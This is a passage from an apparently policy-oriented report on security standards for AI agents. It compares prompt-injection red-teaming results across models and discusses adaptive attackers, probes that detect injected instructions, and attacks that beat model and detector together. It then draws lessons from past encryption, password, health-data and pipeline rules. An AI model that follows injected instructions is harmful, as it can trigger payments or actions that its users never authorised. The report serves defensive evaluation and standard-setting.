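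The term "adaptive" also covers a wide range of attackers. In a smaller comparison against an older Gemini model with its product defences on, an open-source adaptive attack succeeded in two of 80 AgentDojo scenarios, and a version of DeepMind's attacker succeeded in six within 25 attempts. Either attack would satisfy a clause that required only adaptive testing.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) gives results on a fixed benchmark that Gray Swan compiled from its contests. A single attack on the model succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. The corresponding figures for Claude Opus 5 were 0.4 and 4.8 percent, so Fable 5.1 looked several times safer.

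Gray Swan also ran an adaptive attacker against the same models on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic reports the results with and without "probes", which detect injected instructions in what the agent reads. The figures below are for models that reason before they answer.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
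|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Here Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1, the reverse of their order on the fixed benchmark. The benchmark's coverage beyond coding does not explain the reversal, because only 0.3 percent of its coding attacks worked on Fable 5.1, even with 15 tries. A buyer who chose by the fixed score would have picked the model that did worse against an adaptive attacker. If the sample clause's limit of one success in 1,000 applied to these coding tests, only Sonnet 5 with probes would pass, by a narrow margin.

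(The adaptive attacker had one large advantage and one handicap. It had trained on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier Claude models, and Gray Swan did not retrain it for the new ones.)

These figures can't sensibly be compared. DeepMind counted scenarios with harmless goals, while Anthropic, in its adaptive test, counted attempts to compromise a coding agent. OpenAI's 3.77 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol was an average over attacks hidden in content. Gray Swan's fixed benchmark comes closest to a common scale. Attacks on Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, succeeded 9.2 percent of the time after 15 tries, compared with between 24 and 53 percent for most others. But the Claude models ran with some of Anthropic's safety filters on, while the others ran on public services that may have had their own protections.

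The benchmark also changes. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate after 15 tries as 2.0 percent. By September it was 4.8 percent, but Anthropic's report had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the test conditions had changed. If a contract had required "below 3 percent on the Gray Swan benchmark", Opus 5 would have met the requirement in July but not in September.

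Comparisons within a single contest are more reliable, because all the models face the same attackers under the same rules. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concluded from the 2025 contest that every model could be hijacked, that models differed sharply in how vulnerable they were, and that more capable models were not always safer. These results can help a buyer choose among models, but a standards committee can't use them to determine what level of resistance is safe enough.

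### How much a clean result proves

Suppose each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that a clean test leaves plausible, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The two-part OpenClaw assistant withstood all 649 attacks, which shows only that its attack success rate was below about 0.46 percent. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 blocked every attack in 129 browser scenarios, which supports a rate below 2.3 percent. To show a rate below 0.01 percent, a vendor needs about 30,000 attempts with no successes, or about 47,000 with one.

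A vendor might settle for 0.1 percent, but at that rate an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The odds that somebody pays an attacker are the same whether he sends all 1,000 messages to one company or one message to each of 1,000 companies.

The sample outcome clause, which allows at most one successful injection in 1,000 attempts, looks weaker after this arithmetic. An assistant with a true rate of 0.2 percent, twice the limit, would pass 41 percent of the time, or 79 percent if the vendor could run the test three times and submit the best result. An assistant exactly at the limit would fail about one test in four. With 10,000 attempts and at most ten successes allowed, the assistant at twice the limit would pass only about 1 percent of the time. A drafter who wants the clause to distinguish between these assistants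 should require the longer test and a report of every run.

The published figures include noise of this kind. When Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, the measured success rate rose from 0.15 to 0.20 percent when the probes were added. That is about 12 versus 16 successes per 8,000 attempts, so the increase was probably due to chance.

Assuming independence also overstates the evidence. If every attempt on Fable 5.1 had the same 9.26 percent chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly succeed in every scenario within 200 attempts, but it failed in nine of the 40. The scenarios varied widely in difficulty. For predicting the result in a new scenario, the 8,000 attempts therefore provide much less evidence than 8,000 independent trials would, and perhaps not much more than 40 would. The same applies to the 649 emails, many of which may be variations on a few ideas.

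### Attackers don't pick at random

Aviation engineers have faced a harder version of this problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once could expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

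Finding and fixing faults does not shorten testing enough to make it practical. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 0.1 percent after the sixth, but each remaining fault was rarer and took longer to find. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

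Nobody requires an email assistant to have a failure rate of one in a billion. At half a minute per attempt, 30,000 attempts take 250 hours on one machine, or two and a half hours on 100. Butler and Finelli themselves accepted that a system might reach even very strict targets if it rarely receives inputs in use but engineers can test it quickly. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that engineers can measure reliability in at least one meaningful case, but doubted that standards would make it an explicit objective because they cannot measure it in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that the levels anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest", but such levels would be good enough for many agents.

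The 3/*n* calculation predicts future failures only if future inputs resemble those in the test. Tests of flight software can roughly meet this condition, since turbulence does not depend on the autopilot's weak points. Agents are harder to test because an attacker looks for their weak points and can choose an input that no tester thought of.

DeepMind's results show that testing with weaker attackers can badly understate an agent's failure rate. When the attacking agents ran Gemini 3.7 Flash, they broke none of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. By the usual formula, this supports a failure rate below 3 percent for scenarios of that kind. When the attackers ran a stronger model, the failure rate was 13 percent. The 3 percent bound held only for attackers no better than Gemini 3.7 Flash. Kurakin and colleagues think that skill at these attacks goes along with general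 hacking ability, which has been improving fast. A certificate issued this year may therefore be weak evidence of resistance to an attacker using next year's model.

Butler and Finelli also examined the practice of multiplying failure rates, which is valid only if the failures are independent. A vendor whose model obeys 1 percent of injections and whose detector misses 1 percent might use it to conclude that only 0.01 percent get through. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran a million inputs through them. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. An attacker makes the problem worse because he can search for text that fools both the model and the detector. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still worked against a model and several detectors together.

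Extra layers of defense can still help. Anthropic's probes cut the rate of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But a vendor cannot calculate the combined rate by multiplying the rates for each layer, so it has to test attacks against the whole product.

Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments could refute a claim of extreme reliability but never establish one. Nasr and colleagues take nearly the same view of agent defences, saying that a good test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Failing a standard's test is therefore much stronger evidence than passing it. An auditor who finds that a stranger's email can trigger a payment has shown that the product is vulnerable, but an unsuccessful search shows only that these testers did not find such an attack in the time they had. A certificate would be more accurate if it described the attacker and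 the effort instead of calling the product "resistant to prompt injection".

### Updates and rehearsed tests

A test result applies only to the configuration tested. Sonnet 5 followed injected instructions in seven of the 40 coding scenarios, and the later Fable 5.1 did so in 31, although vendors often assume that switching to a newer and more capable model can only help. A company that had certified its coding agent with Sonnet 5 and then upgraded to Fable 5.1 would have needed to test the agent again.

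An auditor may not be able to tell from a product's name which model is being tested. When one of Anthropic's filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in about half of the coding runs on the Gray Swan benchmark, though it made no noticeable difference there. Settings can also change unnoticed. Gray Swan found that some earlier results for models "without thinking" came from models that had been thinking, because a default setting had changed. A small vendor's test laboratory could make the same mistake as these specialists.

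A standard that relies on testing therefore has to specify which changes require a new test. Requiring a full public contest after each update would be impractical, because the 2025 contest ran for three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. An automated attacker can make thousands of attempts in about a day. A standard could reasonably require an automated adaptive test after every change of model, tools or detectors, and testing by people only at longer intervals.

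Repeating the same test makes it less useful, because developers learn what is in it. They may do this innocently, by training on published attacks to make their models safer. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Dziemian and colleagues accordingly withheld most of their successful attacks from the public, but gave each participating developer the attacks that had worked on its own models. Although sharing them is right for users' safety, it makes them much less useful for testing the developer's next model.

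The source of the attacks can bias a fixed test even when no model has been trained on it. When researchers replayed attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL against Claude Opus 4.5, none succeeded. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Whoever compiles the test can therefore make a strong model look perfect by collecting attacks that worked on weak ones, so vendors should not choose the attacks, and testers should develop some of them during the test.

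Contests can supply new attacks. Gray Swan held six contest rounds between late 2025 and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest, with large prizes, that targets agent software as companies deploy it. Its results would be closer to what a buyer needs to know than most published figures, which describe a model in a simulated office.

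### Why testing still has a place

Testing has weaknesses, but inspecting designs is not a substitute for it. Attacks were needed to expose the defects in Jing's system and the separated computer-use agent's vulnerability to branch steering. An auditor who checked only for separation would have approved both systems.

A test also applies to designs the committee has never heard of. A tester can run a single-model loop, CaMeL and any later design on the same invoice tasks and compare how many tasks each finishes and how many thefts each allows.

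Tests can also improve without any change to the rule. If a clause defines the attacker by skill, knowledge and effort rather than by a list of attacks, testers can use stronger attacking models as they appear. DeepMind's attacker became more effective simply because the model inside it improved. The drawback is that a product that passed in 2026 may fail unchanged in 2027, and its vendor may object that it could not have known what it had to build. That would be a fair complaint about most product standards, but it is weaker for security standards because criminals will have the stronger models too.

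Testing is best at identifying agents that resist injections poorly. An agent that obeys half of all injections has about a 3 percent chance of resisting all of five independent attempts. Running five attempts costs almost nothing, and many current models would fail a test only slightly harder than that. Distinguishing a very good agent from an almost perfect one is expensive and may not succeed.

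Dziemian and colleagues and Kurakin and colleagues ran some of the most extensive attacks so far, and both groups recommend defences beyond training the model. Dziemian and colleagues mention designs that keep untrusted content from influencing the agent's choice of actions. Such designs also make test results easier to interpret. If a vendor claims that its invoice assistant is "99.9 percent resistant", testers have to estimate a rate, and the estimate depends on their choice of samples and attackers. If the vendor claims that no message can cause a payment to an account outside the supplier register, testers only have to look for one that does. A single success disproves the claim and usually points to a fault that a programmer can fix. If they find none, the vendor's case still rests on how the software works, which an auditor can check, rather than on the number of failed attempts.

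## The record of encryption and access-control rules

Committees that wrote rules for encryption and access control also had to choose between naming a mechanism and requiring a result. Some of their rules are now old enough for us to judge how well they worked.

### DES and the approved list

The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 to protect federal agencies' sensitive but unclassified information. The standard specified a single algorithm in full, which makes it a clear example of a design rule. There were good reasons to require one algorithm, since two offices can exchange encrypted files only if they use the same one, and few people outside the intelligence agencies could tell a good cipher from a bad one at the time.

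DES has a 56-bit key, so there are 2⁵⁶ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in 1977 that a machine costing about $20 million could try them all in a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built one for less than $250,000. It tried about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try them all in nine days, and it found the key to a test message in 56 hours. In two decades of study, cryptographers had found no attack on the rest of the algorithm that was more practical than trying keys.

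The end of DES was therefore foreseeable, but its withdrawal took another seven years. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard (DES)* (1999) retained DES alongside Triple DES, which runs the algorithm three times. Meanwhile, NIST held an open competition for a successor, in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's candidates. NIST approved the winner, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), in 2001. The Commerce Department withdrew DES in May 2005 because, as NIST (2005) put it, DES "no longer provides the security that is needed".

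By the time of its planned withdrawal, other standards depended on DES. Johnston (2004), in *Pease circulate as appropriate*, alerted the engineers working on the 802.16 wireless standard to the plan because their baseline encryption mode used DES, although AES had been available for three years. NIST had also based FIPS 113, a federal standard for detecting altered data, on DES. In the Federal Register's *Proposed Withdrawal of Ten (10) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2005), NIST proposed withdrawing FIPS 113 and nine other standards, which it called obsolete because nobody had updated them to match current industry standards.

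Officials reviewed DES about every five years and renewed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and, for older systems only, 1999. Scheduled reviews like these are of limited use until a replacement is available.

Requiring a particular algorithm also doesn't ensure that products implement it correctly. FIPS 140, first published in 1994, addresses this by requiring laboratory tests as well as approved algorithms. A vendor submits its cryptographic module, the hardware or software that does the encrypting, to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory checks the module's outputs against known correct answers and examines how it generates, stores and erases keys. At higher security levels, the laboratory also tries to tamper with the device. NIST considers data that a US agency encrypts with an unvalidated module to be unencrypted.

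Other rules can then refer to the validation scheme instead of repeating it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), for example, require federal login systems to use validated cryptography but don't name a cipher. The scheme also gives NIST a way to retire an algorithm. When NIST withdrew DES, the validation programme published NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005), which gave agencies two years to stop using it.

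The tests work because an encryption algorithm, unlike an agent's task, has one correct output for every input. Even for encryption, the approach has had serious failures. The approved list once included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator. In 2007 cryptographers publicly suspected that it contained a backdoor, but NIST did not advise against using it until 2013. In 2017 researchers showed that chips made by Infineon had been generating weak keys for at least five years, although some of the affected products had FIPS 140 certificates. Estonia had to update about 750,000 identity cards. The fault was in a shortcut for choosing prime numbers, which the testing had not caught, and not in RSA, the named algorithm.

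A certificate also covers only one version of a module. If a vendor repairs a flaw, the repaired module may need a new validation, and until that is complete, customers must choose between the certified version and the repaired one. Agents would face this problem more often because they change far more frequently than encryption chips.

### Payment cards

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds merchants through their contracts with banks and card companies. For years it required "strong cryptography" when card data crossed a public network, and gave SSL/TLS, the protocols behind secure web addresses, as an example. The standard required the encryption to be strong without mandating a protocol, but the example gave merchants reason to assume that using SSL/TLS was enough to comply.

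In October 2014 researchers at Google published POODLE, an attack on SSL 3.0 that nobody could prevent without abandoning the protocol. In April 2015 the payment card industry's standards council responded by banning SSL and early versions of TLS from new systems immediately and giving existing systems until the end of June 2016 to stop using them. In December 2015 it postponed that deadline by two years, because merchants still had customers and equipment that could not use anything newer. In the meantime, merchants still using the old protocols had to write a plan for reducing the risk and migrating. Shop terminals could keep using the old protocols if the operator could show that the terminals were not vulnerable to the known attacks.

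The final deadline came 44 months after POODLE, which is slow for a flaw in a system that carries card numbers but quick compared with DES. The replacement, a later version of TLS, had existed since 2008, which probably helped. The council also did not have to rewrite the underlying requirement, because SSL no longer counted as strong cryptography.

PCI DSS 4.0, published in 2022, made the choice between design and result explicit. For most requirements, a company can now follow the "defined approach", which is the stated control with a stated test, or the "customised approach", in which it meets the requirement's stated objective by other means. The customised approach takes considerably more work, because the company has to analyse the risk and document, test and monitor its control, and the assessor has to devise a test for a control that may exist nowhere else. Companies that assess themselves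 cannot use the customised approach, and a few requirements, such as the ban on keeping a card's security code after a payment, do not allow it.

This is close to the equivalency clause that Coglianese and Nash described. It is unclear whether the customised controls are as safe. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of breach rates between the two routes, and companies able to use the customised route are likely to be better at security anyway, which could skew the results.

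### Health data, where encryption became "addressable"

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first proposed security rules under the health-data law HIPAA in 1998. The draft would have required some form of encryption on open networks such as the internet. It would also have required organisations to verify users by at least one method from a list that included passwords, biometrics, physical tokens and telephone callback, in which the system rings the user back.

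HHS removed most of this from the final rule, less than five years after the draft, and explained why in the Federal Register (2003). Commenters had objected that naming three kinds of access control would exclude others, including ones not yet invented. HHS agreed and deleted the names. It also deleted the list of ways to verify users, after some organisations asked for its removal and others asked for additions. One suggested way of checking data, "double keying", was a practice from the days of punched cards.

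Encryption became an "addressable" specification. An organisation must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate for it, and adopt it if so. Otherwise, it must record the reason and use an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. In effect, HHS added a process rule for deciding whether the design rule applied. HHS argued that interception on dial-up lines was very unlikely, that encryption was a financial burden, and that small and rural providers had no simple way to exchange encrypted email with patients. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Issues New HIPAA Security Rule* quotes the department's broader argument that health organisations differed so much that it would be "impossible to dictate a specific solution" for all of them.

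All of this was sensible in 2003, but the rule stayed in place after the reasons for it had gone. Dial-up disappeared and encryption became cheap and was often built into the device, yet an organisation could still decide against it based on its own risk analysis. In January 2025 HHS proposed to end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" and make encryption mandatory, with limited exceptions. The Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) reports that the department's investigators had found that many organisations might not be documenting their security measures at all. Inspectors can enforce very little of a process rule when organisations keep no records.

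HHS had planned to finalise the proposed rule in May 2026, but according to the EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026), the department has since moved it to its list of long-term actions, with a target of July 2027. The 2003 rule, as amended in 2013, remains in force. HHS estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year. Compliancy Group (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that more than 100 organisations wrote to the health secretary in December 2025 asking him to withdraw it.

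The EHR Association represents companies that sell health-record software, so its members would bear some of the cost. It reports broad support among commenters for mandatory encryption and multi-factor login, but also complaints about rigidity and a 180-day deadline. It estimated that the work would take a single software developer more than 12,700 hours.

The EHR Association also objects to the wording of the encryption clause, which would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without stating whose. In its *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026), the vendors ask HHS to be more specific, because they would otherwise have to guess what complies. They point out that HHS's own guidance on data breaches already cites particular NIST publications. However, they would prefer HHS to cite a set of health-industry practices that the responsible programme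 last updated in 2023. A rule that refers to an outside source stays current only if someone keeps funding updates to that source.

European law takes the open approach further. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account the state of the art and the cost. It lists encryption among the measures to use "as appropriate". This wording does not go out of date as technology changes, but a company may learn what it required only after a breach. The UK regulator fined British Airways £20 million in 2020 over an attack that exposed the data of more than 400,000 customers. Although Article 32 does not mention multi-factor authentication, the regulator listed its use on staff and supplier accounts among the measures the airline should have taken.

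### Encryption and lost patient data

The case for requiring encryption by law depends partly on whether encryption reduces data loss. In *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, Miller and Tucker (2011) examined this question using data on 4,325 US hospitals from 2005 to 2008. An annual industry survey recorded whether each hospital used encryption, and volunteers at the Open Security Foundation collected news reports and official records of data breaches. In an average year, 1.9 percent of the hospitals had a publicised breach.

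Miller and Tucker found that, after allowing for size, finances and other computer systems, hospitals with encryption software had a yearly chance of a publicised breach 0.4 percentage points higher than hospitals without it. The extra cases mostly involved lost equipment and fraud by insiders.

The obvious explanation is that hospitals with more to lose from a breach buy more encryption. To separate this from the effect of encryption itself, Miller and Tucker compared states with different breach-notification laws. Many states had begun to require organisations to tell people when their data leaked, and some of these laws exempted encrypted data completely. The exemption gave hospitals a reason to buy encryption that was unrelated to their own risk of a breach. In states with the full exemption, the share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after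 it, compared with a rise from 50 to 54 percent in states without the full exemption. Using this difference, Miller and Tucker estimated that encryption raised the yearly chance of a publicised breach by 1.5 percentage points.

That figure is hard to take literally. About half of the yearly records came from hospitals with encryption, so an effect of 1.5 points on all of them would account for roughly two fifths of all publicised breaches. Miller and Tucker suggest that the estimate may apply only to hospitals that bought encryption because of the law, and that these hospitals may have installed it less thoroughly than those that wanted it anyway. This is speculation, but if true, it would weaken the case for mandating a technique.

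The study also counts incidents rather than measuring harm, so a lost laptop whose data nobody can read counts the same as one whose data anybody can read. Miller and Tucker think encryption very likely limits the damage when thieves take data. The survey did not record how much of its data each hospital encrypted. Only eight cases involved hacking, which many people would expect encryption to hinder, and all eight were at hospitals that had encryption.

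In 2006 a thief stole a laptop containing the records of 28,400 patients from a nurse's car in Detroit. The data was encrypted, but the nurse kept the username and password with the computer. The hospital would have passed an audit that checked only whether it used encryption. Under a state law that fully exempted encrypted data from breach notification, it would not have had to tell the patients. Such an exemption works as a deemed-to-satisfy design but omits an essential condition, that the key has not been compromised. Massachusetts and New York included that condition in their exemptions.

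### The Orange Book and the Common Criteria

The US Defense Department published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* in 1983 and revised them in 1985. People called the document the Orange Book, after its cover. It sorted computer systems into classes, and each class combined particular mechanisms with a degree of assurance that they worked:

- C2 required individual logins, permissions set by the owner of each file, an audit log, and the clearing of memory before another user could have it.
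- B1 added labels such as "secret" on files and users, with rules that even a file's owner could not override.
- B3 required a reference monitor small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.
- A1 added no functions to B3, but the vendor had to verify the design by formal methods.

A vendor had to build the military labels to earn a high degree of assurance, even if its customers were banks with no use for them. The classes were designed for shared computers and did not fit other products, so the government had to publish separate interpretations for networks and databases. Evaluations could take years. When Windows NT 3.5 received its C2 rating in 1995, the rating applied only to a machine with no network connection, although such connections were becoming common.

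The Common Criteria, which the United States developed with Canada and several European countries in the 1990s, separated security functions from assurance. A vendor lists its product's claimed security functions in a "security target" and separately picks one of seven assurance levels, which determine how closely a laboratory examines those claims. Buyers with a common need can write a "protection profile", a reusable list of requirements for one kind of product.

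This gave vendors much more freedom, and they could choose to claim little. Windows 2000 was certified in 2002 at the fourth level, but the profile it met assumed that users were not hostile and required protection only against casual or accidental attempts to break in. The level indicated how carefully a laboratory had checked the product against that profile, so a buyer who saw only the level would not have known how undemanding the profile was. A test report for an agent can mislead in the same way if it gives a success rate without describing the attacker.

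The countries in the scheme later partly restricted that freedom. Since 2014, they have generally recognised one another's certificates above the second level only if the product meets a profile they developed together. Their rules had moved from fixed mechanisms to the vendor's own claims, and then to shared requirements for each type of product.

The Orange Book's requirements for a reference monitor have outlasted its evaluation classes. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. These properties do not depend on any particular operating system. Four decades later, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes almost the same component for agents.

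### Password rules and their reversal

For about thirty years, security rules required people to mix letters, digits and symbols in their passwords and to change them every few months. Regular changes seemed reasonable when organisations first adopted them, because cracking a password could take months and a monthly change might come before the attacker finished. A change also locks out anyone who has secretly stolen the old password, but a thief who steals one at a random point in a 90-day cycle still has 45 days, on average, to use it.

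A 2004 NIST guideline endorsed password composition rules and included a way of scoring a password's strength. The guideline's author, Bill Burr, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of the advice and had found hardly any data on real passwords to base it on.

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) studied 51,141 hashed passwords from closed accounts at the University of North Carolina. The university had required users to change their passwords every three months. Each password had to contain a letter, a digit and a symbol, and users could not reuse one within a year. The researchers cracked as many passwords as they could. For 7,752 accounts, they recovered at least one password that the user had later replaced.

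They then simulated a thief whose stolen password had just expired. Their program made small changes to the old password, such as turning "tar!heel1" into "tar!heel2", and learned from other accounts which changes to try first. It found the later password in 41 percent of accounts, taking under three seconds each on average. That speed assumes the thief can test guesses on his own computer. Against a website that locks an account after a few wrong guesses, the program broke 17 percent of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average when it succeeded. If a user had made such a change before, the program's chance of success rose to 63 percent.

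Stronger passwords did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues ranked the accounts by password strength, using NIST's own scoring method, and divided them into fifths. The weakest fifth had the most accounts broken, at 54 percent. But 40 percent were broken in the strongest fifth, compared with 22 percent in the second weakest. Perhaps people who have worked hard on one good password are reluctant to invent another.

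The sample comes from a single university and leans towards crackable passwords, since Zhang and colleagues had to crack one before they could guess the next. They showed that expiry, which annoyed millions of people every few months, did much less than its supporters assumed, though it still kept their program out of 59 percent of accounts.

In 2017 NIST reversed its advice and recommended against composition rules and routine expiry. Its July 2025 revision prohibited both for anyone who wants to conform. Login systems "SHALL NOT require subscribers to change passwords periodically", though they must force a change if there is evidence that the password was stolen. They must also reject passwords on a list of common or leaked ones, and require at least 15 characters where the password is the only protection. NIST (2025) reports that the revision took almost four years, two public drafts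 and nearly 6,000 comments.

The prohibition came 15 years after the study. PCI DSS 4.0 still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits, so a service cannot conform fully to both documents. NIST also cannot correct the auditors' checklists, contracts and software defaults that people copied from its earlier text.

### Multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires users to prove their identity in two different ways, usually with a password and something they have, such as a phone or a hardware key. Regulators have increasingly made it mandatory, and the evidence for it is much better than it ever was for password expiry.

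In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023), Meyer and colleagues at Microsoft studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor authentication reduced the risk of compromise by 99.2 percent overall, and by 98.6 percent where the password had already leaked. In 2019, Google reported research with two American universities in which codes sent by text message stopped all automated attacks, 96 percent of bulk phishing attacks and 76 percent of targeted attacks, while hardware security keys stopped all attacks of all three kinds.

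Both companies sell login systems, and neither assigned the protection at random. Organisations that turn it on early are probably more careful in other ways. Some attackers may also move on to accounts that lack it, in which case the benefit would shrink as more accounts adopt it. But only a very large bias could explain a hundredfold difference, and the two companies found the same pattern using different methods, including that text messages protect less well than stronger factors.

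Some evidence also comes from a mandate in European law, which has required two-factor authentication for most electronic payments since about 2019 to 2021, depending on the country and the type of payment. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that fraud on card payments was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the requirement may not apply. Cross-border payments are also riskier for other reasons, so the mandate does not explain the whole difference. The same law requires each approval of an online payment to be valid for only one amount and one payee. Approvals for an invoice assistant should be limited in the same way.

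Many login systems asked the user only to tap "approve" on a phone, so attackers who had a password sent request after request until the owner gave in. An attacker got into Uber this way in 2022. Other systems asked the user to compare two codes before approving, but tired users could approve without comparing them. NIST's 2025 guidelines no longer accept code comparison and instead require the user to transfer a code from one device to the other, which is difficult to do by accident.

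The structure of the guidelines allowed NIST to drop one method without abandoning the requirement. At the middle of its three assurance levels, NIST requires two distinct factors and lists the types of device that qualify. It also requires services to offer at least one phishing-resistant option, which US agencies must use for their own staff. At the top level, phishing resistance is required for everyone. Phishing resistance means that the login must fail if the user is on a fake website, even if the user believes the site is real. A vendor with a new kind of device can design it to meet this definition, and an older device that doesn't meet it drops out of the top level without any change to the definition.

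### Why some rules held up

The encryption and access-control rules that held up had mostly specified designs that outsiders had already tried hard to break, and the organizations responsible for the rules had a way to remove those designs later.

| Named technique | Evidence when the rule named it | How its owner replaced or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| DES (1977) | New, with some design reasons secret | Open competition, then withdrawal after 28 years |
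| AES (2001) | Several years of public attack | Still approved |
| SSL, as an example of strong cryptography | Wide use, with known weaknesses | Ban with a deadline, postponed once |
| Orange Book classes (1983) | Sound research, little commercial experience | A new scheme in the 1990s |
| Password composition and expiry | Almost none | Advice reversed in 2017, prohibited in 2025 |
| Multi-factor authentication | Decades of use, later large measurements | Individual methods removed, requirement kept |

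DES does not fit this pattern well. It was new in 1977, and many cryptographers distrusted it because the government kept some of the reasons for its design secret. It still resisted attack until computers became fast enough to try every key. The government's experts may have tested it more thoroughly than outsiders could know, or its success may have been luck. Either way, a committee without the support of a signals-intelligence agency should not expect the same result.

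Independent evidence seems to matter more than age in judging whether a design is mature. Password expiry was standard practice for decades, yet nobody had measured what it achieved. The separated designs for agents still have little independent evidence behind them, since few have faced determined rivals like those who attacked AES.

Naming a design early gives up some option value, and being able to change the design later reduces that loss, even if the original choice was good. The rule's owner has to be able to change the list of approved designs without reopening the whole rule, as NIST can with approved algorithms and HHS cannot with HIPAA. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), HHS proposed its last large revision in July 2010 and finished it in January 2013. The current revision will also have taken two and a half years if HHS meets its present target, and HHS has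 already pushed that target back.

These cases are a poor sample, however. They are famous, often because something went wrong, and controls that work for thirty years without incident attract few studies. Nobody can test whether agencies would have done better in the 1980s if they had chosen their own ciphers instead of using DES, though many would probably have done worse. How long a rule lasts is a bad measure of its worth, since password expiry lasted a long time without being a great success. It is also easy to find conditions that separate six cases once the outcomes are known. A fairer test, which apparently nobody has done, would take every control in one old catalogue, such as the first edition of NIST's SP 800-53 from 2005, and trace what became of each.

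## The record of rules for industrial systems

Computers open the valves on pipelines, balance power grids and monitor nuclear reactors. Engineers call these control systems operational technology (OT), as opposed to the information technology (IT) that handles a company's email and accounts. The two are often connected, so an attacker who gets in through an email may be able to reach a valve. Regulators have tried to prevent this with design rules, outcome rules and mixtures of the two. For US pipelines, they switched from one kind of rule to the other within a year.

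### Pipelines after the Colonial attack

In May 2021 criminals infected the business computers of Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The company shut down its fuel pipeline for six days as a precaution, and panic buying caused shortages at filling stations along the US East Coast. Until then, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport checks, had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines.

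TSA issued its first directive within three weeks. It required operators to report incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines. The second directive followed in July. According to FCW's *TSA preps second pipeline cyber directive* (2021), a TSA official had told lawmakers that it would be "rather prescriptive". The directive applied to about 100 operators, which carry 85 percent of the country's natural gas and hazardous liquids.

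Dragos' *U.S. Transportation Security Administration Pipeline Security Directives* (2022), a brief from an industrial security company, explains why operators struggled with the directive. For example, they had 120 days to reset the passwords on all their OT equipment. This is routine in an office, but some industrial controllers do not support it, and on others it can interrupt operations or create a safety hazard. Operators usually change control systems during planned maintenance, which may not fall before a regulator's deadline. TSA also treated the directive as sensitive information, so operators could not freely show it to the contractors and vendors whose help they needed.

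In August 2021, GPA Midstream (2021) and six other trade associations told TSA that operators might have to choose between complying with its directive and running their pipelines safely. The directive allowed operators to propose alternative measures, but the associations complained that TSA had not explained how it would judge proposals, how long it would take or what an operator could do if TSA refused. They also argued that operators were best placed to design defences against new threats, but could not do so while TSA withheld its threat intelligence.

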